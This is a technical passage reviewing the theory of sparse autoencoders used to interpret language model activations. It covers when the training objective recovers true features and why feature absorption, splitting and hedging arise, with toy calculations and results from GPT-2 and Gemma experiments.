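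Cui and colleagues also claim that, with as many latents as features, W = Gᵀ is the only optimum in this limit apart from reordering. This is false in general. Suppose four features point in the positive and negative directions along the two axes of a plane. Turning all four latents by 45 degrees still gives zero loss, by the identity for ReLU(u) above, but no latent has a cosine above 0.71 with any feature. The proof covers two perpendicular features and extends the conclusion to all other cases without further argument. Sparsity would again favor the true dictionary, because it uses one latent for each single-feature input, while the turned one uses two.

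Cui and colleagues give two examples of what goes wrong when several features are active. In the first, three features share two dimensions. Feature 1 has a dimension to itself, while features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along the other. Their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). With W = Gᵀ, the latents have strengths 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The reconstruction is perfect, but the squared errors in the strengths add up to 1.28. Feature 2 is the strongest feature, but its latent is weaker than feature 1's. Cui and colleagues call this feature shrinking, although an L1 penalty doesn't cause it.

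No method could recover the strengths in this example from the activation alone. Features 2 and 3 at strengths 1.0 and 0.8 produce the same activation as 0.2 and 0, or 5.0 and 4.8, because their contributions cancel except for the difference of 0.2. A preference for sparse codes selects 0.2 and 0. A different loss or a better encoder would not help, because the autoencoder already has the right dictionary and the sparsest exact code. It's also debatable whether this code is wrong in any sense that matters for interpretability, since the later layers can't recover the cancelled amounts from this activation either.

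The second example uses the triangle of red, green and blue, turned by 90 degrees, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The encoder returns 0.3 for red and zero for green and blue, which Cui and colleagues call feature vanishing. The reconstruction error is 0.03, a quarter of the activation's squared length, while the squared errors in the strengths sum to 0.50.

Part of this failure is unavoidable because equal amounts of the three colours cancel. The 0.3 common to all three adds nothing to the activation, which is the same as for red at 0.4 and green at 0.2. An exact search for the sparsest nonnegative code would return those two values, with squared errors in the strengths totalling 0.27. The encoder causes the other 0.23. When only red and green are present, each at strength 1, nothing cancels completely and the sparsest nonnegative code is correct, but this encoder still returns 0.5 for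 each.

However, training would not necessarily lead to this encoder. Cui and colleagues present W = Gᵀ as an optimum at any level of sparsity if the overlapping directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons. This is true for opposite pairs, where the loss is zero, but not for the triangle. Suppose every row of W becomes longer by a small fraction ε. Inputs with one colour then have an error proportional to ε². But when two colours have similar strengths, the original reconstruction was too short, so the error falls in proportion to ε. The total loss therefore falls if ε is small enough. With four latents instead of three, an autoencoder could reach zero loss by using both directions of two perpendicular axes.

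What survives these objections is a formula for how errors in the strengths can stay hidden from the loss. If the decoder has the true directions, and eⱼ = aⱼ − zⱼ is the error in the strength of feature j, then

‖x − x̂‖² = Σⱼ eⱼ² + Σ eᵢeⱼ(gᵢ · gⱼ),

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features. The first sum is the error in the strengths, and the second is the gap between rebuilding the features and rebuilding the activation. For the opposite pair in the first example, both errors are 0.8 and the cosine is −1. The first sum is 1.28 and the second is −1.28, so the reconstruction error is zero.

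More generally, any combination of errors for which e₁g₁ + e₂g₂ + … = 0 leaves the reconstruction error unchanged. With 16,000 features in 768 dimensions, such combinations form a space of at least 15,232 dimensions, restricted only by nonnegativity and sparsity. Cui and colleagues use the formula to motivate a reweighted loss, and conclude that complete recovery is "mathematically impossible under realistic sparsity". Their examples don't support such a general conclusion. In the triangle, nonnegative codes with at most two colours are unique, so recovery fails on such inputs because of the one-layer encoder.

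### What single-feature inputs can establish

Tang and colleagues drop the requirement that encoder and decoder share their weights. To make the loss manageable, they approximate it by considering only inputs with one active feature:

L̃ = M₁‖g₁ − Dσ(Eg₁)‖² + M₂‖g₂ − Dσ(Eg₂)‖² + …

Here σ is the encoder's last step, such as ReLU or TopK. The weight Mⱼ is the probability that feature j is the only one active, multiplied by its mean squared strength. Each term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds one true direction, so L̃ is zero exactly when

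Dσ(Egⱼ) = gⱼ for every feature j,

provided every feature sometimes occurs alone.

This condition constrains the autoencoder's output but not how the latents combine to produce it. According to Tang and colleagues, the equations have many solutions if there are more latents than features. They show a solution for four features in which L̃ is close to zero but no learned direction matches a feature.

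Three colours and three latents are enough for such a solution. Let the latents be yellow, magenta and cyan, pointing directly away from blue, green and red. Since the three colours sum to zero, yellow plus magenta gives red, yellow plus cyan gives green, and magenta plus cyan gives blue. The encoder produces these codes if each of its rows is twice the matching decoder column. For red at strength 1, yellow and magenta have a cosine of 0.5 with the activation, which the encoder doubles to strength 1, while cyan gets a negative value that the ReLU removes. The autoencoder reconstructs every single-colour input perfectly, yet no latent has a cosine above 0.5 with any colour.

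Like the tilted pairs, this example requires two active latents for one feature. With k = 1, the condition Dσ(Egⱼ) = gⱼ forces some decoder column to point along gⱼ, so zero loss would imply that the dictionary contains every true direction. An L1 penalty would also be higher for yellow, magenta and cyan, whose summed strength is 2 on an input where the true dictionary needs 1. The zero-loss condition shows that reconstruction does little to determine the features without strong sparsity, but it doesn't show that sparse objectives in general have optima with the wrong features.

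Dictionaries with the same L̃ can also have different errors on inputs with several active features. When red and green are both active at strength 1, the encoder just described gives yellow a strength of 2, twice the correct amount, and the squared error is 1. The true dictionary with W = Gᵀ has an error of 0.25 on the same input, although L̃ = 0 for both. The full loss is L̃ plus the contribution from inputs with two or more active features, so L̃ = 0 is necessary but not sufficient for a perfect autoencoder.

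Whether that omitted contribution is small depends on how many features are active. Tang and colleagues prove that, if n features are independently active with probability 1 − S each,

|L − L̃| ≤ n²(1 − S)²C, for 1 − S ≤ 1/n,

where L is the reconstruction loss and C is the largest squared error on any input. The factor n²(1 − S)² is an upper bound on the probability that two or more features are active, and the error on those inputs is at most C.

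The average number of active features is n(1 − S), so the theorem requires an average of at most one. When the average is exactly one, the bound equals C, which is uninformative because L and L̃ both lie between zero and C anyway. If n is large, about 37% of inputs then have one active feature and 26% have more. The approximation is much better when the average is 0.1, where the bound is 0.01C and only about 5% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one.

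If 40 true features were active on average, matching the number of active latents in the Pythia-160M autoencoders, the formula would give a bound of 1,600C, far outside the theorem's range. The synthetic benchmark that Tang and colleagues built to test their theory is also outside that range. It has 1,000 features and S = 0.99, so ten features are active on average and the bound is 100C. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may degrade at moderate sparsity.

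They also give a bound on L̃ for an autoencoder that has the true directions in both encoder and decoder. The bound is n²M²(M₁ + M₂ + …), where M is the largest cosine between two features, and they describe the result as near-zero loss. But an autoencoder that always outputs zero has L̃ = M₁ + M₂ + …, since the true directions have length one, so the bound is lower than this only if M is below 1/n. In the benchmark, where n is 1,000 and M is 0.1, the bound is 10,000 times the loss from always outputting zero. The true dictionary's loss may be far below its bound, particularly if a TopK step removes the small overlaps.

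The proof needs features to be independent as well as sparse, because two features that always occur together are both active with probability 1 − S instead of (1 − S)². A child feature never occurs alone, so its weight Mⱼ is zero and L̃ doesn't depend on how the autoencoder represents it.

### Recovering a direction and recovering when it is active

A latent can be wrong by pointing in the wrong direction or by being active on the wrong inputs. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (ICML 2026) treats these errors separately and finds that getting the direction right does not generally imply getting the inputs right, or vice versa. The two coincide only under special conditions, such as when inputs dominated by a single feature are the main influence on the objective.

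The tilted latents have the right activity but the wrong decoder directions. For positive multiples of v, both latents of a pair are active exactly when the feature is present, and their strengths are proportional to its strength. A researcher who looked only at which inputs activate them would find two perfect detectors for the feature. But at a tilt of 80 degrees, their decoder directions are nearly perpendicular to v, so adding one of them to the network's activation would mostly change something other than the feature.

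Bal found the opposite error in trained autoencoders, where some latents passed the cosine test for a feature but were never active when that feature was present. This happened with 2 of 22 matching latents in a well-trained autoencoder and 17 of 22 in a degraded one. Some of those 17 had an absolute cosine similarity of 0.9998 with their feature.

Bal traces these failures to two causes. In the degraded autoencoder, other latents filled the k places instead of the latents with suitable directions. The second cause also occurs in good autoencoders. The toy network stores some features in opposite directions, and the usual recovery score ignores the sign of the cosine, so a latent for one feature also counts as a match for its opposite. The ReLU keeps that latent at zero when only the opposite feature is present, so deleting the latent doesn't affect the opposite feature. Moving the activation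 along the latent's direction, with the appropriate sign, still changes that feature strongly.

A signed cosine would avoid this second kind of false match. For example, the yellow, magenta and cyan dictionary recovers all three colours perfectly by absolute cosine, because each latent points in exactly the opposite direction to a different colour. But when a colour occurs alone, the latent matched to it is the only one that is off.

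Even when the signs and directions are correct, a one-layer encoder may not be able to reproduce the right activity. The event-regimes paper calls this a representability gap, which depends on how well a ReLU applied to a single weighted sum can approximate the ideal rule for switching a latent on. In the triangle of colours, let the activation be (x₁, x₂) and suppose at most two colours are present. The ideal rule gives red a strength of x₁ + x₂/√3 on inputs with red and green and x₁ − x₂/√3 on inputs with red and blue, so no single weighted sum can match it on both.

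The encoder can't even turn the red latent on exactly when red is present. Red is present in activations that cover 240 degrees of the plane, from the green direction through red to the blue direction. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a straight line, which covers at most 180 degrees. With the encoder direction (1, 0), for example, the red latent is off when red has strength 1 and green has strength 3, because x₁ is then −0.5. More generally, the Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* describes each encoder as a projection onto a set of allowed codes and argues that an autoencoder can succeed only if that set suits the geometry of the data.

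If nearly every input contained only one colour, the straight line would be good enough, since it would only have to separate red from green and blue. More data would not remove the difficulty on mixed inputs. The event-regimes paper likewise attributes several failures to the objective itself, evaluated on the whole distribution rather than a finite sample. In its model, a candidate direction scores highly if much of the unexplained activation projects onto it above a sparsity threshold. This score alone can cause merging and splitting. Absorption arises over successive selections, because each direction the autoencoder selects changes what remains for the next one to explain.

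## What does the objective prefer when one feature occurs only with another?

Much of the argument so far has relied on inputs that contain only one feature, but a child feature always occurs with its parent. For example, if a language model has one feature for tokens that start with S and another for the word "short", the second never occurs without the first.

### The two-feature calculation

Let the perpendicular unit vectors v₁ and v₂ be the directions of the parent and child features. Each feature has strength 1 when present, so the only nonzero activations are v₁ and v₁ + v₂.

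The true dictionary reconstructs v₁ + v₂ with two active latents at strength 1, so the L1 norm is 2. A second dictionary keeps the column v₁ but replaces v₂ with d₂ = (v₁ + v₂)/√2. Since v₁ + v₂ = √2 d₂, it reconstructs the same activation with a single latent at strength 1.41. For inputs with only the parent, the L1 norm is 1 under either dictionary. Both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, so their losses differ only in the penalty, which is 0.59λ lower under the second dictionary on every input that contains the child.

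A one-layer encoder can compute the cheaper code exactly, without any offsets:

z₁ = ReLU(v₁·x − v₂·x), z₂ = ReLU(√2 v₂·x)

For the activation v₁ this gives strengths of 1 and 0, and for v₁ + v₂ it gives 0 and √2. The first latent's decoder direction matches the parent's exactly, but its encoder subtracts the child, so the latent is off whenever the child is present. This is the simplest form of absorption. Comparing decoder directions would not reveal the absorption, at least for the parent.

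No dictionary of any width has a lower loss on these inputs than the absorbing dictionary. By the triangle inequality, the summed strengths of the latents are at least the length of the vector they rebuild, with equality only if all the active latents point the same way. The two activations have lengths 1 and √2, and the absorbing dictionary's summed strengths equal these lengths. The conclusion also holds with shrinkage. With b at zero, the lowest possible loss on an activation of length r is λr − λ²/4, provided r is above λ/2, and only a latent pointing along the activation attains it. The absorbing dictionary is therefore a global minimiser, and the true dictionary isn't.

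Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave the effect its name and showed that a continuous downhill path leads to it. They tilt the second column towards the parent by an amount δ, to v₂ + δv₁, and change the first encoder direction to v₁ − δv₂. Reconstruction stays perfect for every δ from 0 to 1. In their proof the L1 cost of an input with both features falls from 2 to 1, but this overstates the gain, because the second column grows from length 1 to length √2 along the way. If the columns keep length one, the cost is

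1 − δ + √(1 + δ²),

which still falls at every step, though only to √2.

Training does find this solution. Chanin and colleagues generated activations from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and trained an autoencoder with four latents and an L1 penalty. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, each latent matched one feature in both encoder and decoder. The researchers then made one of the rarer features occur only with the common one, still on 5% of inputs. The common feature's latent now stayed off whenever that rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's latent pointed along the sum of the two directions. The other two features kept their own latents.

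### Limits on the number of active latents

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that TopK autoencoders strictly favour absorption too, because it reduces the number of active latents on an input with both features from two to one. But the TopK loss contains only the reconstruction error, so using one fewer latent helps only if the autoencoder can use the freed slot for something else. With k = 1, the true dictionary has a squared error of 1 on v₁ + v₂, while the absorbing dictionary has none. With k = 2, both have zero error, so their losses are equal.

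The toy evidence for absorption without an L1 penalty comes from an autoencoder with a tight limit on active latents. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK autoencoder on 12 features, with k = 2, which allows an average of two active latents per input. Ten of the features each appeared independently on 15% of inputs. The parent appeared on 40% of inputs, and the child on 60% of those. Inputs therefore contained 2.14 features on average, slightly more than the limit. Absorption reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.9, just within the limit, and the autoencoder learned a clear absorption pattern. In a language model, thousands of features could use the k active latents, so freeing one will usually improve reconstruction at least a little.

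### A child that sometimes occurs alone

The swap depends on the child never appearing without its parent. Rebuilding v₂ alone from v₁ and d₂ requires √2 d₂ − v₁, but a latent can't have a strength of −1. The closest nonnegative code leaves a squared error of 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the true dictionary has a lower loss than the full swap once the child appears alone in more than about 11% of the inputs that contain it. A third latent along v₂ could rebuild v₂ alone, which would make the swap worthwhile again.

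Smaller tilts can still lower the loss. A small tilt δ reduces the penalty by about λδ on inputs with both features and adds an error of about δ² on inputs with the child alone. If the child appears alone in a fraction q of the inputs that contain it, the best tilt is about λ(1 − q)/(2q). This tilt goes to zero as λ does, and is only 0.05 for q = 0.5 and λ = 0.1.

Variation in the strengths has a similar effect. Suppose the parent has strength a₁ and the child a₂, and the child's latent points along v₂ + δv₁. The code is then

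z₁ = a₁ − δa₂, z₂ = a₂√(1 + δ²),

and it rebuilds the activation exactly as long as a₁ is at least δa₂. The objective therefore favours a tilt at least as large as the lowest ratio of parent strength to child strength in the data. On most inputs with both features, the parent's latent is then active but too weak, which Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption. The argument by Jin and colleagues for the L1 penalty covers only a special case of this, because the code they assume requires the ratio of the two strengths to be the same on every input.

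With a tilt of δ = 0.78, the formula closely fits a toy run in which the parent's strength varied. When parent and child both had strength 1, the parent's latent had a strength of 0.22 and the other latent 1.27. When the parent's strength was 0.9, its latent fell to 0.12, and at 0.75 the latent was off.

In another run, Chanin and colleagues let the child occur alone on 5% of its inputs and again found partial absorption. On inputs with both features, the strengths were 0.67 for the parent's latent and 1.05 for the child's, which implies a tilt of about 0.32. The objective doesn't explain a tilt that large. At the reported λ of 0.00003, the tilt lowers the sparsity penalty by about 0.000008 per occurrence of the child. Reconstruction error on the inputs with the child alone adds about 0.005 when averaged over all the child's occurrences, or 0.0001 if the loss also averages the error over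 the 50 dimensions. Either way, the true dictionary has the lower loss. Unless this run used a much larger λ, its absorption comes from where training stopped, not from the objective.

### Is absorption a mistake?

When the strengths are fixed, the activations alone can't show that the absorbing dictionary is wrong. A network with the features "starts with S but isn't *short*", along v₁, and "short", along v₁ + v₂, would produce the same activations. These two features never occur together, and they describe the data more sparsely than the parent and child do. The failure therefore comes partly from the data, which don't determine the features, and partly from the objective.

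If the strengths vary, the activations fill a wedge, which gives more information about the directions. When the parent is sometimes almost absent while the child is strong, the edges of the wedge reveal both directions, as they did for red and green. If the parent is always at least half as strong as the child, the wedge ends at v₂ + 0.5v₁, and the activations don't reveal the child's own direction. We would then need outside evidence to call the result an error, for instance that the network's later layers use v₁ in the same way whether or not the child is present.

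### A condition on every optimum

The two-feature case is an instance of the condition that Dorrell derived for every optimum of the L1 objective with nonnegative codes. The analysis assumes an exact search for the codes, not a one-layer encoder. Divide each latent's strength on an input by its average over all inputs, and call the result rⱼ. For every latent i in an optimal dictionary, the list

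(1 − dᵢ·d₁, 1 − dᵢ·d₂, …, 1 − dᵢ·dₘ)

must be a weighted average of the lists (r₁, r₂, …, rₘ) from inputs on which latent i is off. In geometric terms, it must lie in their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them. The directions of the latents thus limit how the latents may occur together.

For two latents whose directions have cosine c, the condition requires 1 − c to lie between the smallest and largest values of r₂ on inputs where latent 1 is off. The same must hold with the latents swapped. The upper limit comes from lowering latent 1 by a small fraction ε of latent 2's strength whenever latent 2 is active, and adding εd₁ to latent 2's column to compensate, much as in the two-feature case. This leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Weakening latent 1 lowers the penalty, but the second column is now longer by about εc, so latent 2 must be stronger once the column is rescaled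 to length one. On average, the summed strengths fall by ε(1 − c) times latent 2's mean strength.

The exchange fails on inputs where latent 2 is active and latent 1 is off, because latent 1 would have to become negative. Raising latent 1 by a constant on every input, and subtracting the same amount from b, would prevent this. The constant must be ε times the greatest strength latent 2 reaches while latent 1 is off. The pair is stable if this change raises the objective more than the exchange lowers it, and this condition gives the upper limit on 1 − c. Running the exchange in reverse gives the lower limit.

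In a nested pair, the child is never active without the parent, so r₂ is always zero when the parent is off, and the condition reduces to 1 − c = 0. An optimal dictionary can therefore contain latents for both the parent and the child only if the two latents have the same direction, whatever the angle between the true features.

Dorrell illustrates the condition with three datasets of two features each. The features are independent in the first dataset and strongly correlated in the second. Both datasets pass because each feature covers a wide range while the other is off. In the third, at least one feature is always active, so neither falls to zero while the other is off. The lower limit is therefore positive, and closely aligned directions fail the condition. Dorrell trained two-latent dictionaries on all three datasets with the features at various angles, and the latents mixed the two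 features noticeably only where the condition predicted it.

Absorption makes a nested pair pass the test, because the parent's latent and the child's latent are then never active together, and while one is off the other is sometimes absent and sometimes at full strength. Dorrell explains feature splitting in the same way. Suppose every base64 input consists of digits, letters or ASCII characters, with a child feature for each. Once each child's latent has absorbed the parent, no inputs remain for a general base64 latent, so the dictionary contains only the three specific ones. If the children cover only some of the cases, the parent's latent remains for the rest. On this account, a split dictionary is no evidence that the network lacks a general feature.

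### What an optimal dictionary can leave out

A related condition applies to features that have no latent. Suppose the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to rebuild contains a missing feature with direction u. Let s be its strength minus its average strength, and σ² the variance of s. In an optimal dictionary, −dᵢ·u must lie between the smallest and largest values of

λs/(2σ²)

on inputs where latent i is off. Adding a little of the missing pattern to latent i would reduce the error if dᵢ has a component along u. But keeping the latent nonnegative would require a constant increase, which the L1 penalty makes costly. A larger λ therefore lets more structure remain unexplained.

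If the missing feature varies widely while latent i is off, the allowed range is broad and the dictionary can omit the feature. Dorrell's contrasting example is a dictionary with a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador". No labradors appear on inputs where "dog" is off, so s has a single value there and the condition permits only one cosine, which is positive. An optimal "dog" latent therefore can't be perpendicular to the labrador direction and must include some of it. A weaker dependence makes the omission unstable only at some angles. If "yellow" reaches full strength only during "daytime" and is otherwise weak, omitting it is unstable when the "daytime" latent points away from it, but not when the latent points towards it.

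### Testing the conditions on GPT-2 small

Dorrell tested both conditions on an L1 autoencoder with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. About 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of a sample of 65,024 tokens from OpenWebText, the autoencoder's training corpus. None of their 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% of tokens raised the totals to 8,800 latents and 77 million pairs, again without a violation. Dorrell also tested some, but not all, sets of up to 100 latents and found no violations.

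The same autoencoder did produce violations on French and German Wikipedia and on code. Some of its latents respond to foreign words in English text. On French text, such a latent is active almost everywhere, so grammar latents, such as one for "as" and "like", are active only when it is. In English, the grammar latents are nearly always active without it. The autoencoder also produced violations when applied to other layers of GPT-2, with 146 pairs at layer 4, 22 at layer 6 and 3 at layer 10, but none at layers 7 and 9. The residual condition failed only on code, where the violations were marginal for the main autoencoder but clear for one with 768 latents, which would have needed up to 1.9 times its actual penalty to satisfy the condition.

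The violations show that the dictionary isn't optimal for the new data, as expected, since it was fitted to different data. They don't show that the latents' meanings are related as parent and child. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its own autoencoder, where a latent for words like "today" and "weekdays" was active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was. The time latent was only weakly active on the political words, and the two concepts are unrelated. The exchange that produces absorption depends on which latents are active together, so it can occur between latents with unrelated meanings.

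Passing the condition on the training corpus is weak evidence, because the condition uses the largest value a latent reaches while the other is off, and a single token can set that value. A latent active on 0.5% of tokens is about 200 times as strong when active as it is on average, and the condition never requires more than twice the average. One token on which the latent reaches 1% of its usual active strength while the other is off is therefore enough to pass at any angle, and a one-layer encoder could easily produce such an activation by mistake. Even a pass without such errors would not show that GPT-2 lacks nested features, because absorption and splitting remove them from the dictionary.

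### Measuring absorption with first letters

To detect absorption in a language model, researchers need a parent feature whose presence they can check independently. Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a token. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by further words, and recorded its activations at the word in question. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict each letter from the activations, on 80% of the tokens and tested them on the other 20%. They then examined autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection for this model.

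For each letter, the researchers took the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. None of the autoencoders classified first letters as well as the probes did. Autoencoders with low L0 tended to have latents that were usually right when active but missed many tokens starting with the letter. Those with high L0 tended to have latents that missed fewer of these tokens but were more often active on tokens starting with other letters.

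For example, in one layer 3 autoencoder with an L0 of 59, the latent for "starts with S" had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81 but missed the token "short". A latent specific to the word "short" was active instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S latent's. But it was about five times as strong on "short" as the S latent usually was on S words, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

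Chanin and colleagues then checked whether the model used that contribution. They measured how far the model's score for the correct letter exceeded its average score for the others, and how much this margin changed when they set a latent to zero. Removing the "short" latent had a far larger effect than removing any other. After they deleted the probe direction from that latent, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. These interventions show, as the activations alone can't, that the model gets the first letter of "short" from the same direction as for other S words, even though the latent that seems to represent that direction is off.

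The researchers turned this case into a measurement with four steps:

1. They find all the latents that together represent a letter. Some autoencoders split "L" into uppercase and lowercase, which doesn't count as absorption. A further latent joins the set if it raises the F1 score of a classifier built from the set by more than 0.03.
2. They collect tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which every latent in the set is off, sampling 200 if a letter has more.
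3. For each of these tokens, they estimate the effect of removing each active latent on the model's answer.
4. They count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next latent by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly. It was higher in wider autoencoders and at lower L0. It showed no clear trend across layers 0 to 17 and varied widely between letters. Absorption also appeared in L1 autoencoders trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and in TopK autoencoders trained on the Llama model.

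Both trends agree with the two-feature calculation. A latent for a specific word can absorb the first-letter feature only if the dictionary has room for that latent, and wider dictionaries have room for more words. Stronger pressure towards sparsity increases the benefit of activating one fewer latent. However, the comparison does not isolate these causes, because autoencoders that differ in width or L0 also learn different latents. It also covers only one family of parent features, whose hierarchy is unusually strict because a word's spelling fixes its first letter.

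The rate probably underestimates absorption because it excludes cases where several latents share the absorbed direction and cases of partial absorption, where the main latent is weak but not off. Chanin and colleagues report that the thresholds matter less, and that any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would work equally well. The method stops at layer 17 because, from about layer 18, the model has already moved information about the first letter to the position where it writes its answer, so removing a latent at the original word has little effect.

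### Features that only come in combinations

Features can also depend on each other without being strictly nested. In images of coloured shapes, a colour always occurs with some shape and vice versa, but no particular colour implies a particular shape. An informal toy experiment used two colours and two shapes, with exactly one colour and one shape in each input. A small network stored the features in two dimensions, with the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. L1-penalised autoencoders were then trained on the network's activations.

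The alternative to the four true directions is a set of four diagonal ones, each standing for a combination such as "red circle". They are turned 45 degrees from the true directions, as in the counterexample to Cui and colleagues, so both sets reconstruct every activation exactly and differ only in their L1 penalty. For strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average penalties are as follows.

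| Inputs | True directions | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| One colour and one shape, equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| One colour and one shape, independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 75% with a single feature, 25% with both | 0.63 | 0.77 |

With equal strengths, all activations lie on the diagonals, so nothing in the data identifies the original colours and shapes. It is hard to call the combinations a failure here, and they are the optimum of the objective, but the autoencoders often didn't find them. A commenter on the experiment observed that very few settings of the learning rate and λ produced latents close to the diagonals, and suggested that training in so few dimensions might tend to get stuck.

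With independent strengths, the autoencoders almost always learned the combinations, even though the combinations' advantage under the objective is only 6%. A few runs with a high learning rate and a small λ found the true directions, but other runs that learned combinations reached a lower loss, as expected from the table.

This dataset also shows that satisfying Dorrell's condition doesn't guarantee a local minimum of the loss. The true directions satisfy the condition for both pairs and whole sets of latents, because the other colour and both shapes still cover a wide enough range while one colour is off. But rotating all four latents together by a small angle lowers the loss in proportion to the square of the angle. The condition doesn't account for this decrease because it considers only effects proportional to the size of the change.

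The true directions give a lower loss than the combinations once inputs with a single feature make up more than about 22% of the data, assuming that the network still stores the features on perpendicular axes. In the experiment, such inputs made up 75% of the data, and the loss for the true directions was about 18% lower. The autoencoders found the true directions more often than before, but still not reliably, and neither the learning rate nor λ had a consistent effect. Those that learned combinations had therefore settled on a solution with a higher loss.

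## What does it prefer when there are too few latents, or too few may be active?

The training objective rewards absorption because it makes the code sparser, but when a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features, the squared error alone can favour the wrong directions. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes how latents then mix in parts of correlated features, which it calls hedging. A dictionary with enough latents has much the same problem if too few of them may be active at once.

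### One latent for two features

Suppose the activations contain two perpendicular features, each with strength 1 when present, and the autoencoder has a single latent. Its reconstructions have the form b + zd, so they all lie on one line. Without a sparsity penalty, the best latent points along the first principal component of the activations, the direction in which they vary most, because that line gives the lowest squared error. A ReLU encoder can reach the nearest point on this line for every input by computing d·x plus a constant large enough to keep z from going negative.

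Let v₁ and v₂ be the variances of the two strengths, with v₁ the larger, and let c be their covariance. If d tilts from feature 1 towards feature 2 by an angle θ, the variance of the activations along d is

v₁ cos²θ + v₂ sin²θ + 2c sin θ cos θ.

The squared error is the remaining variance, so the best tilt maximises this expression. Setting the derivative to zero gives

tan 2θ = 2c / (v₁ − v₂).

A feature present with probability p has variance p(1 − p). The quantity c is the probability that both features are present minus the product of their separate probabilities. The table shows the best direction when feature 1 is present on 25% of inputs and feature 2 on 10%.

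| Inputs with feature 1 that also have feature 2 | Correlation | Best tilt | Cosine with feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.19 | −14° | −0.23 |
| 10% | 0 | 0° | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 | 14° | 0.23 |
| 30% | 0.38 | 23° | 0.39 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 28° | 0.48 |

The latent points along feature 1 only when the features are uncorrelated. In the last row, feature 2 never occurs without feature 1, so the pair is nested. The tilt also depends on how similar the two features' variances are. If feature 2 were present on 20% of inputs instead of 10%, a correlation of just 0.1 would tilt the latent by 26 degrees.

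Chanin and colleagues trained one-latent autoencoders on data of this kind, with feature 1 present on 25% of inputs. When feature 2 was independent and present on 20%, the latent matched feature 1, and b contained feature 2 at strength 0.2. This agrees with the calculation, because the best line passes through the average activation. They then nested the features, with feature 2 present on a fifth of the inputs that had feature 1. The latent's cosine with feature 2 was about a quarter of its cosine with feature 1, matching the formula's ratio of 0.25. When the features were negatively correlated, the latent acquired a negative component of feature 2.

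A stronger L1 penalty removed the mixing only when the features were positively correlated and feature 2 sometimes occurred alone. In that case, a tilted latent is also active on inputs with only feature 2, which raises the penalty. In a nested pair, feature 2 never occurs alone, and a negative tilt doesn't make the latent active more often. Adding a second latent let the autoencoder recover both features under positive and negative correlation, even with a weak penalty.

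For a nested pair, though, adding a second latent replaces hedging with absorption. Hedging tilts both the encoder and decoder directions of a latent, while absorption changes only the parent's encoder direction. The two errors also change in opposite directions with dictionary width, so narrowing a dictionary to avoid absorption tends to increase hedging.

### Looking for hedging in language models

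If a latent has mixed in part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature gets its own latent. Chanin and colleagues tested this by adding 64 latents to trained autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They trained each extended autoencoder and a copy without the new latents on another 250 million tokens. They then measured how much of the difference between the two versions' old decoder columns lay in the space spanned by the new columns, and subtracted the result for 64 random directions.

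In one case, a single added latent came to respond to CSS files linked in HTML. The existing latent whose component along the new latent's direction shrank the most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking such files. Across autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, measured hedging was much higher at widths of 4,096 and below, and remained above zero at 65,536, the largest width tested. Varying L0 between about 5 and 200 had a much smaller effect.

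These scores are hard to interpret as amounts of hedging. Random directions are a lenient control, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The new latents probably lie in the high-variance directions, and ordinary drift in the old latents would too, so drift alone could produce scores above the control. The decline with width is also partly built into the measure, which averages over all the old latents. Adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by half, but a dictionary of 65,536 by only 0.1%. The CSS example is more informative about the mechanism, although it is a single case.

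### Setting L0 too low

Suppose the autoencoder has a latent for each of the two features, but only one latent may be active per input. When both features are present at strength 1, the true dictionary must leave one out, for a squared error of 1. Tilting the active latent towards the missing feature by an angle θ reduces this error to 1 − sin 2θ, or about 1 − 2θ for small θ. On inputs with only the active latent's own feature, the tilt adds an error of about θ². A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the total error.

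*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) extends this argument to any number of perpendicular features. It proves that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the squared error if some inputs have more than k active features. The proof covers TopK autoencoders that use the same directions in the encoder and decoder and have no offsets.

They also trained BatchTopK autoencoders on five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so that two were active on average. The first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four. With an average of two active latents, the autoencoder recovered all five features. The researchers then started another autoencoder at the true dictionary and lowered the average number of active latents to 1.8. Training moved the latents for the other four features towards the first feature, but not towards each other. When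 the correlation was −0.4, those four latents acquired a negative component of the first feature. When there was no correlation, the latents didn't mix features.

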